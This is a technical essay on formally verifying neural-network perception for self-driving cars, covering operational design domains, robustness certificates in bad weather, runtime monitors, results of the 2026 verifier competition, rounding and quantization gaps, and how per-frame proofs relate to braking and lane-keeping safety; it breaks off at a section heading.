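| Encoding | What the proof ranges over | How to check whether it covers a new frame |
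|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | images near a recorded one | compare the frame with every recorded image |
| Learned scene condition | images whose late-layer values lie in the recorded region and which a classifier flags | run the monitor and the classifier |
| Image generator | images the generator can produce | search for the closest image it can produce |
| Sampled certificate | most random changes to one recorded image, under a chosen distribution | none, since the certificate does not identify the images that may fail |

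A frame recorded a thirtieth of a second after a verified image will usually fail the first check, because an edge that shifts by one pixel changes some brightness values by far more than the ε that verifiers can handle on realistic images. Current generators do badly on the third check because their images still differ noticeably from real ones. Only the monitor and the classifier are easy to run on every frame of a drive.

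### Writing down the operational design domain

Someone also has to write down the operational design domain (ODD), and road engineers often write it as a tree. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes such trees, with general concepts near the root and increasingly specific features on the branches. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites two standards for road vehicles, the British PAS 1883 (2020) and the international ISO 34503 (2023). *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) sorts the contents of a driving dataset into six layers and includes the sensor layout in the description, which is useful partly because a network trained on images from passenger cars may work less well from another viewpoint.

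A branch labelled "heavy rain" is no easier to turn into constraints on pixels than "the road bends right". Even physical ranges are awkward to work with. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines an ODD for a detector that finds runways during landing. The ODD requires distinctive runway markings, a normal approach to exactly one runway, an unobstructed view of the runway, and clear daylight without fog or rain. Six ranges define a normal approach, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle of at most 10° either way. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 synthetic training images of an existing dataset against these ranges, and only about 64 per cent fell inside. They could not check the weather because the dataset does not record it.

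The ranges also poorly predict where the detector works. The published rates imply that it made errors on about 22 per cent of the test images outside the ranges and about 20 per cent of those inside, even though it was trained only on images inside them.

No verification study of a driving perception network seems to have measured how much of a written ODD its input set contains. A rough calculation suggests that the share is tiny. A modest ODD with ten attributes, such as precipitation, lighting and road type, and four possible values for each has 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. The colour world model of Akinwande and colleagues varied the height of the sun within one virtual town, so its proofs would cover only a few of them. In the Audi study, Cheng and colleagues had to assume that recordings from one segment of motorway represented the whole ODD.

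Counting combinations is still not enough, because some are far more common than others. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that test images must match the ODD's proportions as well as include all its parts. For example, if a classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs, its measured accuracy is 94 per cent on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent on 100 cats and 900 dogs. With Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats, it is 90.7 per cent. Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the tree, specifying how often each value occurs and how the values depend on each other. A coverage figure for a driving proof requires the same information, since a set that contains nearly all frames from a dry summer may contain far fewer from November.

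### Certificates and bad weather

Fog is a large change to an image. Suppose it lets through 70 per cent of the light from each object and adds a grey haze, so that a pixel of brightness x becomes 0.7x + 0.24. A black pixel then rises from 0 to 0.24, so a pixel box would need an ε of at least 0.24 to contain the foggy image, far more than in any of the Boeing proofs. A network that provably withstands small changes might still cope better with fog, even if the proof does not cover it.

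Real weather greatly affects driving detectors. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset. The standard accuracy score fell by up to 62.9 per cent from its clear-weather level, with the worst result at night. The least robust detector, a transformer-based design called DETR, kept an average of 69 per cent of its clear-weather score across the four conditions. The two datasets also differ in camera and location, which may account for part of the loss. The night score is less precise because the night images contain only 22 trucks, yet trucks are one of four equally weighted classes in the average.

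Mahin and colleagues did not certify their detectors, and nobody seems to have certified a driving detector and then tested it in real fog. The available evidence on whether certificates predict the results of such tests comes from small classifiers.

In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) studied randomized smoothing, the noise-averaging approach that Chiang and colleagues applied to a detector. They used small colour photographs with artificial corruptions and computed each prediction's certified radius, the size of attack it could provably withstand. The radius shrank by more than half in the worst cases under brightness and contrast changes, fog, frost and snow, but much less under corruptions that resemble pixel noise. Other networks, trained for robustness but without certificates, remained accurate on the same images,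 so the images were not simply too hard.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports a more favourable result for certificates. It trained handwritten-digit classifiers with the verifier's bounds in the objective and tested them on 15 corruptions absent from training. These classifiers generalised better than ordinary ones to many of the corruptions, but failed on brightness. The classifiers with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the best on the corruptions. Training for certificates may therefore help in some conditions, but an engineer could not use certified accuracy to choose a network for fog.

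Certificates may not even carry over to new images of the same kind. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images the verifier could certify at ε = 0.007 averaged 54 per cent with a standard deviation of 29 points. Le and Cao also split their 100 test images into halves and measured how closely the networks' results on one half correlated with their results on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for photographs of frost on Mars. Ten networks and 50 images per half are too few to estimate the lower correlation precisely, but it is still a reason not to generalise from a few dozen certified frames to a whole road network.

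Artificial corruptions are an uncertain substitute for real ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to artificial corruptions did not carry over to real changes in the data. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict real ones much better than others. Anyone with certified detectors could run the missing experiment on the weather images that Mahin and colleagues used, by checking whether the detectors rank the same by certificate as by performance at night. A partial match would mean little with five or fewer detectors.

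### How often monitors catch unfamiliar scenes

If the encoded inputs leave out many scenes, the vehicle depends on a runtime monitor to detect them. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on their runway detector. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the six ranges in the ODD. The second measures four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and warns if any is extreme compared with the training images. The third checks whether values just before the detector's output fall inside boxes recorded during training, much like the monitor that Cheng and colleagues' proof requires.

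The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The detector made an error on 20.2 per cent of them, by missing the runway, placing its box badly or reporting a false one. Dario and colleagues give rates as shares of all images. Converted to shares of the detector's errors and of its correct results, they are:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
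|---|---|---|
| ODD ranges | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Late-layer boxes | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The late-layer monitor has the best ratio, but it misses four errors in five. It also wrongly rejects 6.6 per cent of all images, which would mean about two false alarms per second for a camera recording 30 frames a second. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) notes that unnecessary interventions make a vehicle's perception system less available. Dario and colleagues conclude that current availability is too low for safety-critical use.

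They also added artificial corruptions to the test images. In the heaviest fog, the image-property monitor caught 96 per cent of the detector's errors but also rejected 94 per cent of its correct results, leaving almost no output to use. The late-layer monitor caught 27 per cent of errors in the same fog. Under the heaviest pixel noise, it accepted 87 per cent of the images, and the detector was wrong on 89 per cent of those.

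A proof that uses a recorded region remains formally valid on those noisy images, because the values are inside the region. But if noise severe enough to ruin the detector usually leaves the values within their recorded limits, a monitor that raises no alarm is weak evidence that the scene resembles the training data.

Missed objects are especially hard for the late-layer monitor, because it examines the values behind each box the detector reports and a missed object may have no box. *TRIM* (2026), a study of detectors that use laser scans, points out that a missed object may leave no candidate at all, so a monitor cannot rely on confidence values alone. It also cites work on such detectors in which early layers were more useful for monitoring than the final ones. If the same is true of camera-based detectors, the best layer to monitor may be so early that a solver cannot analyse all the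 layers after it.

*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) tested three networks that label every pixel of a street scene on real road images from new places. The networks had been trained mostly on German cities, and the new images came from the United States, Israel and other parts of Germany. The researchers rejected any pixel whose outputs were too far from those typical of its predicted class. This greatly reduced the share of wrong labels, even on the new datasets, but left fewer pixels labelled. Their illustrative requirement was a risk of at most 15 per cent, where risk is one minus the IoU of the predicted and true regions, with at least half the pixels labelled. The networks' published scores correspond to a risk of 17 to 20 per cent on new images from the original dataset, so the networks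 would need to reject some pixels even there. A car that cannot label half the picture would often have to slow down or stop.

### The case against specifying perception at all

Some researchers doubt that anyone can write an adequate input constraint for perception. They usually cite a 2018 survey of formal specifications for neural networks by Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, which stresses that verification is most meaningful when the specification is good. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that perception has no formal specification. Henriksson and colleagues write that a pedestrian cannot be completely defined in terms of an image. Dario and colleagues add that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. On this view, every proof about perception concerns a substitute for the original task, so a successful proof provides little information about the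 task itself.

Wiesbrock objects on more practical grounds that a single failure does not make a neural network defective, because counterexamples can apparently always be found, and that only the failure rate in realistic use matters.

Ruling out a specific failure requires much less than a complete definition of the input scenes. In Cheng and colleagues' proof for the Audi network, the input property φ could include other scenes as long as it missed no right bend. Specifying local robustness requires only a person's label for one image.

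How well this reply works depends on the failure. "Far left" is the same range of outputs on every right bend, so a loosely drawn set of scenes can be good enough. For a missed pedestrian, the forbidden outputs depend on where the pedestrian stands, so φ has to supply that position for every image. So far, verifiers have obtained positions only from labels on recorded images or from the inputs of a generator, so the question of which images these leave out remains. I think the sceptics are right that nobody can prove a network sees what a person sees, but their argument is much weaker against properties expressible as a few fixed inequalities on the output. For those properties, the open question is how many real scenes φ misses.

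### A measurement that could settle coverage

People can count missed scenes without defining them. For a proof that uses a recorded region and a scene classifier, the procedure would be:

1. Fix the region and the classifier, and finish the proof.
2. Draw frames at random from new drives throughout the ODD.
3. Count a frame as uncovered if its late-layer values fall outside the region, or if a person sees the scene condition in it and the classifier does not.

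Suppose engineers check 3,000 independent frames and find none uncovered. If the true uncovered share were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.001, so we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.1 per cent of frames are uncovered. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so this limit is about 108 uncovered frames an hour. To lower it to one an hour, engineers would need about 324,000 independent frames with none uncovered.

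Independent frames are much harder to collect than consecutive ones. Three thousand consecutive frames last 100 seconds and show one stretch of road in one kind of light, often behind the same lorry. If the encoded inputs include the first frame, they probably include the next, so checking it adds little information. Dario and colleagues had the same problem when they divided their training images. Images of the same runway were so similar that they kept them all in one part, and their 7,868 usable images came from only 27 runways.

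Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such groups. If each drive contributes m frames and the correlation between frames from the same drive is ρ, then n frames are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 drives of 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth 3,000/50.5, or about 59. The 95 per cent limit then rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent, which allows more than 5,000 uncovered frames an hour. It is better to take one frame from each of 3,000 drives.

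Uncovered frames also tend to occur consecutively. The 108 uncovered frames in an hour could be scattered single frames, which a tracking system might bridge, or they could be 3.6 consecutive seconds at a tunnel exit, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 50 m.

Finally, rare conditions need separate samples. If 1 per cent of driving takes place in fog, 3,000 random frames include about 30 foggy ones. Even if all 30 are covered, the 95 per cent limit for fog alone is 9.5 per cent. Engineers who want the 0.1 per cent limit in fog need 3,000 independent foggy frames. They must seek out fog to collect them, then weight the results by how often fog occurs.

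## Does the proof hold for the network that runs in the vehicle?

Even when a camera frame lies inside the encoded input set, the proof applies to the car only if the verifier's result is correct and the car runs the network that was verified. Verifiers are large programs with bugs, and a network usually changes between the training computer and the car. Most of the networks that verifiers can handle are also much smaller than the ones that cars use for perception.

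### Results of the 2026 competition

The annual competition gives the best public evidence of what verifiers can do. In 2026, as Ladner and colleagues report, the organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and an extended track added 245 more. A correct answer earned 10 points, an unresolved query earned none, and an incorrect answer cost 150, so one mistake cancelled 15 correct answers. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scored 100, and the others scored in proportion. (Most of the organisers also develop competing tools, but the scoring is automatic and the result files are public.)

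α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Its two developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and it beat tools that research groups had been improving for years. PyRAT followed with 1,814 points and NeuralSAT with 1,726. α,β-CROWN settled 94 per cent of the queries in the main track, but almost a third of those queries concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants).

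The benchmarks closest to vehicle perception give a more mixed picture. The table shows how many queries α,β-CROWN settled, with the 2025 figures from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*:

| Benchmark | Input values that can vary | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 | Proofs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 43 of 45 (96%) | 36 of 45 (80%) | 0 |
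| Reduced YOLOv2 | 8,112 | 61 of 72 (85%) | 66 of 72 (92%) | 66 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | 2 | 39 of 39 | 39 of 39 | 11 |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 93 |
| VGG-16 | one pixel to 150,528 values | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |

No tool proved any traffic-sign query in either year. α,β-CROWN settled fewer queries in 2026, but this doesn't necessarily mean it got worse, because some benchmarks change from year to year. For example, it settled every VGG-16 query in both years, but found one counterexample in 2025 and none in 2026.

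Another tool, NNV, did better on the reduced YOLOv2 in 2025, reporting 71 of the 72 queries safe. Some of those answers may not have been proofs, because NNV's entry included a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. That year NNV also reported 190 of 200 queries about small photographs safe, but a second round of scoring counted 19 of these as wrong. In 2026 it settled none of the YOLO queries.

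### How far this is from a vehicle's detector

A full-size YOLO takes about 150 times as many input values per image as the reduced YOLOv2, and images from road vehicles are often larger still. In nuScenes, a public driving dataset, each car has six cameras that record images of 1,600 by 900 pixels. One image from each camera gives about 26 million values in total, although networks usually shrink the images first.

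The number of parameters only partly determines how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16, which classifies everyday photographs, has 138 million parameters. That is more than YOLOv5x, which has about 87 million and is among the largest detectors with a statistical certificate. VGG-16 can still be verified on some queries because they change only a few pixels, which leaves most neurons stable. CCTSDB-YOLO, a small detector of Chinese traffic signs, is also easy to verify because its queries have only two free inputs.

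The Collins Aerospace benchmark is the only one with as many input values as a full-size YOLO, though its network has just 1.8 million parameters. All six of its queries ended in counterexamples, which a search can find without bounding the network's behaviour on the whole input set, so the competition produced no proof for an input of that size.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Ladner and colleagues also count incorrect answers in the main track, including reported counterexamples that were missing or invalid:

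| Tool | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Agate was an early version, and its developer introduced a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. SobolBox estimates output ranges by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its "safe" answers as unsound. The other tools' errors are harder to excuse. NeuralSAT came fourth overall despite giving 86 wrong answers about the sentence classifiers and eight elsewhere.

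A zero in the last column is limited evidence that a tool is sound. The organisers seldom know the right answer in advance, so a false "safe" usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small transformer networks, ACT reported all 200 queries safe, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT may be better at such networks, or some of its "safe" results may be wrong. The benchmark's designers had removed the queries for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining queries may not reveal unsound verifiers.

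Small errors in a verifier can produce false proofs. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes one that its developers had to guard against. In many networks, a layer's output reaches a later layer by two paths. When the verifier works backwards along both, it must add each constant term once, not once per path. Suppose the correct upper limit on y is 0.6, including a constant of −0.2. Counting the constant twice would lower the limit to 0.4, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that it had proved y stays below 0.5.

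### Benchmarks with hidden counterexamples

One way to catch false proofs is to test verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench for this purpose, using small networks whose counterexamples are hard to find by following gradients. In 2025, all 50 of its queries had a counterexample, so any "safe" result was wrong. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for every query, but NeuralSAT reported 12 queries safe and CORA reported 18 safe.

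Both tools initially earned points for these answers. The organisers had first required a counterexample to violate the property with no tolerance when run on their own machine, and α,β-CROWN's counterexamples apparently fell just short. When the organisers rescored the results with a tolerance of one millionth, all 30 "safe" answers counted as wrong. The same change raised the number of errors in the main track from 55 to 437 for SobolBox and from none to two for PyRAT.

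The 2026 version of the benchmark has 60 queries, only some of which contain planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one incorrect answer, its only one in the main track. Vibecheck gave 53 correct answers and no incorrect ones, while NeuralSAT gave 27 correct and eight incorrect. Such benchmarks are useful for finding bugs, but they test verifiers on artificial networks, so a verifier that passes them could still be wrong about a lane-keeping network.

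### Proof certificates

A more thorough remedy is for a verifier that returns "unsatisfiable" to also produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. Anyone can similarly check a counterexample by running the network on it. Ladner and colleagues name such certificates as a long-term goal for the competition.

The earlier branch-and-bound proof for the two-pixel network, with x₂ ≥ 0.3 and the risk property a₁ − a₂ ≥ 0.5, could become this certificate:

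1. Split on the sign of x₁ − x₂.
2. If it is negative, then a₁ = 0 and a₂ ≥ 0. Together these give a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0, which contradicts the risk property.
3. Otherwise, take a₁ = x₁ − x₂ once, a₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1 once and x₂ ≥ 0.3 twice. Together these give a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0.4, which again contradicts it.

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the sums are right, which it can do in exact fractions. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction like the ones above. A certificate therefore exists for every correct "unsatisfiable" answer about a ReLU network.

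The verifier can still use fast, inexact arithmetic. If rounding turned the weight of 2 for x₂ ≥ 0.3 into 1.999, the checker could make up the missing 0.001 with the constraint x₂ ≥ 0 and would get a limit of 0.4003, still well below 0.5. It would also matter little whether an AI assistant wrote the verifier or whether anyone had read all its code. But the certificate can be very long, because branch-and-bound can create millions of cases and each needs a weighted sum.

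A certificate does not help if the network in the car differs from the one that was verified. The certificate assumes exact real arithmetic, but the car's computer works with finite precision.

### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers store most numbers as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Every operation rounds its result, so the order of operations can change the answer. With ordinary 64-bit numbers,

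(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

If ψ forbade any output above 0.6, the network would be safe with one order of addition and unsafe with the other. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order may depend on the hardware, the software version or the timing of the run.

The discrepancy is not always tiny. The 32-bit format has 24 binary digits of precision, so it cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. As a result,

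(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Verifiers have the same problem in their own arithmetic. LeCates and Wu write that their tool, like other leading ones, computes its bounds in floating point, and that its guarantees hold only if one ignores rounding. The established remedy is directed rounding, in which the verifier always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound in this respect on ordinary processors, though their 2026 entry also had a graphics processor available.

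Directed rounding makes the limits valid for the ideal network, but not necessarily for the deployed one. Suppose a verifier evaluates the last sum in the second order. Every step is exact, so its upper and lower limits are both 1. If the network in the car adds in the first order, it gets 0, which is outside those limits.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call the first kind of guarantee theoretical soundness and the second practical soundness. They prove that a verifier can have one without the other. When they tested several well-known verifiers on networks built for the purpose, the verifiers certified networks that misbehaved when deployed. By their definition, a proof about a deployed network must cover every input the computer can represent and every output that any possible order of operations could produce for each input. They argue that this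 is much harder to compute.

These test networks were deliberately constructed, so the results do not indicate how often rounding would invalidate a proof about an honestly trained network. They matter most to a carmaker that buys a network from a supplier it cannot fully trust. For other networks, it is reasonable to prove the property with a margin. The two-pixel network's output cannot exceed 0.4, so with a threshold of 0.5 the deployed version can deviate by nearly 0.1 without reaching the threshold. But the margin must exceed the largest deviation for any input in φ, and Szász and colleagues show that one cannot assume this deviation is small.

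Fixing the order of operations makes rounding error easier to bound. If the car always adds in one known order, interval arithmetic with directed rounding in the same order gives bounds that are guaranteed to contain the deployed result. Fixing the order loses some of the speed gained by letting the hardware choose it.

### From the training framework to the vehicle's computer

Besides rounding, each conversion between training and driving can alter the network. Engineers typically export the network from the training software to a file in ONNX, the exchange format that verifiers also read, and another program turns this file into code for the vehicle's processor.

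Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, studied this process for helicopters, where regulators expect evidence that the network on board behaves like the one that engineers tested. They distinguish four levels of detail at which one can specify a network:

- the mathematical formulas
- the number format, including what happens when a result is too large for it
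- the exact order of operations, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential
- the assignment of operations to hardware, including how the compiler and processor round intermediate results

ONNX mostly covers the first level, and Valot and colleagues found that even there its definitions sometimes lack critical details. It doesn't define what happens when a result falls outside the range of its number format. In an 8-bit integer format that runs from −128 to 127, for example, 127 + 1 could wrap round to −128 or stay at 127. VNN-LIB 2.0 can specify number types for a query, but that doesn't determine how the vehicle's processor performs each step.

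The engineers also had to change every exported file before the code generators would accept it, and they rebuilt one of the two networks by hand because no generator supported it. A verifier that read the original file would have analysed a different version of the network from the one in the vehicle.

Their proposal is to allow small deviations and calculate how large they can be. For each quality measure that the trained network has passed, they work out how far the deployed outputs can drift before it might fail, then take the strictest limit. One of their networks estimates the helicopter's weight, and the other estimates the loads on the aircraft. They compared the deployed and original outputs on 4,288 and 2,000 test samples:

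| Number format | Largest deviation, weight (limit 0.008) | Largest deviation, loads (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | 0.1 |

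With 32-bit numbers, the code on the embedded processor reproduced the original almost perfectly. BF16, which keeps fewer significant digits than FP16, failed for both networks, as did integers of 12 bits or fewer. The paper also marks 14-bit integers as a failure for loads, although the printed deviations of 0.01 for that format and for BF16 are below the limit. Neither network processes images. The deviations are the largest seen on test samples, and Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof that they stay within the limit to future work.

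Such deviations are large compared with some perturbation sets. Between 0.5 and 1, FP16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so storing a pixel in this format can change it by up to 0.00024. The smallest boxes in the Boeing study had ε = 0.0001. If the car stored its images in FP16, rounding alone could move an image out of the box for which the proof holds.

For a detector, Valot and colleagues move the corner of the predicted box by the permitted deviation in the worst direction and recompute the IoU. If a predicted box of 9 by 9 pixels shares its lower left corner with a true box of 10 by 10, the IoU is 0.81. Moving the opposite corner inward by 0.1 pixels in each coordinate lowers it to 8.9²/100 = 0.79, still well above a threshold of 0.5. Small deviations matter more for confidence values. A detector that discards boxes below 0.25 keeps one at 0.2500001 and drops one at 0.2499999, so a proof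 should require a confidence somewhat above the threshold.

### Preprocessing

Before the camera image reaches the network, software usually crops it, shrinks it and rescales its brightness values. A proof normally starts from this processed image. If the car's software processes images differently from the training software, the network may receive an image that the engineers didn't anticipate and the proof doesn't cover.

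Suppose a row of four pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, where the 1 is a thin lane marking. Halving the row's width by averaging neighbouring pairs gives 0, 0.5. Keeping only the first pixel of each pair gives 0, 1, and keeping only the second gives 0, 0, so the marking disappears. The results differ by at least 0.5 in the second pixel, which is far larger than any pixel box that verifiers can handle on realistic images.

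This is one of the easier gaps to close because cropping, averaging and rescaling are all linear. Engineers can add them to the front of the network as an extra layer, as they do for brightness changes, and let φ describe the picture before it is shrunk. The verifier then has to handle many more input values. The car must also use exactly the same routine, which engineers can check with ordinary software testing.

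### Quantized networks

Vehicle computers often run networks with 8-bit integers to save memory and power. Converting a network to this format, called quantization, rounds the weights and the values between layers to a limited number of steps, which changes the function the network computes.

Quantization can invalidate a proof. Suppose the car rounds both inputs of the two-pixel network very coarsely, to multiples of 0.25. The lowest allowed x₂, 0.3, becomes 0.25, and with x₁ = 1 the output is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which violates ψ. With 256 levels instead of five, the largest output is about 0.404 and the property holds again.

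Verifying the quantized network itself is therefore better. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which uses integers with a fixed scale, as a route to practically sound verification because its rounding error has a known limit. Integer addition also gives the same result in any order, as long as every intermediate sum stays within the permitted range. A verifier can check this condition for every input in φ by bounding the intermediate sums as well as the neurons.

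The difficulty is that rounding turns smooth lines into staircases. To represent a value z rounded to steps of size s exactly, a solver needs a whole number n with

s·n − s/2 ≤ z ≤ s·n + s/2

An 8-bit value allows up to 256 choices of n, whereas a ReLU has only two cases. Stable neurons now add choices too, because their values still need rounding. It takes less computation to let the rounded value lie anywhere within s/2 of z. For the two-pixel network with steps of 0.25, this gives an upper limit of 0.65, compared with a true maximum of 0.5. With 256 steps, the limit is 0.404, which is low enough for the proof.

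The traffic-sign benchmark tests verifiers on networks that are binarized, the most extreme form of quantization. Only three of the 13 tools settled any of its 45 queries in 2026. α,β-CROWN settled 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one, although Vibecheck settled 92 per cent of the main track. No tool proved that a property holds, largely because at least 36 of the queries have counterexamples, but the nine that α,β-CROWN left open suggest that the verifiers also have difficulty with these networks.

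Alternatively, engineers can verify the original network, then use a VNN-LIB 2.0 query about both networks to prove that the quantized copy's outputs never differ from the original's by more than the margin. The extended track of the 2026 competition had 50 queries that, judging by their name, relate networks with the same structure but different weights. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 and PyRAT settled 40, but the networks were for aircraft collision avoidance and had five inputs and 300 neurons each.

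## Does ruling out a forbidden output make the vehicle safe?

Even if a proof holds for the deployed network and every image its camera records, it covers the output for only one frame at a time. Whether the car hits something depends on many frames, the software that tracks objects between them, the planner, the brakes and the other sensors. A verified network can therefore still make a perception error that causes a crash, and some errors that violate the risk property may do no harm.

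### A verified detector that brakes too late

The distance to a car ahead can be estimated from the height of its bounding box in the camera image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall at distance d appears 1,500/d pixels tall, which is 50 pixels at 30 m. Suppose the detector's box for the car at 30 m has the right width but covers only the lower half, so it is 25 pixels tall. Its IoU with the true box is 0.5, which meets the common IoU threshold of 0.5, but the estimated distance is 1,500/25 = 60 m, twice the true distance.

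Now let the camera's car approach a stationary car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and brake at 8 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 · 8) = 25 m to stop. The planner starts braking when the estimated distance falls to 30 m, which leaves a margin of 5 m. If every box has half the correct height, the estimate reaches 30 m when the true distance is 15 m, and the car hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 · 8 · 15) = 12.6 m/s, or about 45 km/h

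A verifier could have proved an IoU of at least 0.5 for every frame of this approach.

The planner's margin determines how accurate the box has to be. Braking must start at a true distance of 25 m or more, so the estimate may exceed the true distance by a factor of at most 30/25. The box must then have at least five sixths of the true height. At 25 m the true height is 60 pixels, and the risk property becomes

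top edge − bottom edge ≤ 50

with the boundary case included to be safe. This is a linear inequality, so it is easier to verify than the IoU as well as more relevant. It also ignores the width, which this planner does not use. A box with the right height and half the width has an IoU of 0.5 too, yet gives exactly the right distance.

### How many missed frames a car can afford

At 20 m/s and 30 frames a second, the car moves 0.67 m between frames. If the detector misses the obstacle just when braking should start, each missed frame uses up 0.67 m of the 5 m margin. The car can still stop in time after seven misses in a row, which use 4.7 m, but not after eight, which use 5.3 m.

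A proof that the detector never misses the obstacle is therefore stronger than this car needs, and a single counterexample does not show that the car is dangerous. The danger depends on how misses cluster. If the detector missed 10 per cent of frames independently, the chance of it missing every frame in a given run of eight would be one in 100 million. But glare lasting half a second could cause 15 misses in a row. A query about one image cannot distinguish these two cases.

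In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) argue for verifying the whole system, because a car's position changes smoothly and an analysis that tracks it over time can tolerate occasional misclassifications.

### Deriving the error limit from the vehicle

One approach starts from what the vehicle must do and works back to what the network must achieve. Take a car that should stay within 0.5 m of the centre of its lane. At each step, the controller removes half of the estimated offset, and wind pushes the car by up to 0.1 m either way. If y is the true offset, e the perception error and w the push from the wind, the next offset is

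y′ = y − 0.5(y + e) + w

If the car starts within 0.5 m of the centre and the error is at most η, the next offset is at most 0.25 + 0.5η + 0.1. The car therefore stays within 0.5 m of the centre as long as η is at most 0.3 m. An engineer can then use a verifier to try to prove that the network's estimate is never wrong by more than 0.3 m.

The limit depends on the controller, so the same perception network could be good enough for one car and inadequate for another. If a controller overreacts and corrects by 1.5 times the estimated offset, the error limit is only 0.1 m.

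Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, carried out this kind of calculation for an electric motor whose speed and current must both stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Starting from estimates of 0.45 for both, they computed a set containing every state the motor could reach within 15 steps of 20 milliseconds. All four controllers they tested would eventually settle the motor if there were no errors, but with estimation errors and outside disturbances of up to 0.05, they proved only three safe. For one of those three, the proof succeeded for estimation errors up to 0.05 and failed for limits of 0.1 and above.

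They tested the perception half separately, on a small network that outputs a number near 0 for an even handwritten digit and near 1 for an odd one. For noise of up to 0.01 per pixel on 100 images, the bound on the output's change averaged about 0.1 for one version of the network and reached 0.29 for the worst image. That worst bound is about 23 per cent of the network's output range, and the motor proof already failed at 10 per cent of the permitted range, though the two scales are not directly comparable. They did not join the two halves, citing a lack of suitable examples and the method's limited efficiency. The method also assumes that the network is exactly right on images without noise, so its bound covers only the effect of the noise.

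### Perception contracts

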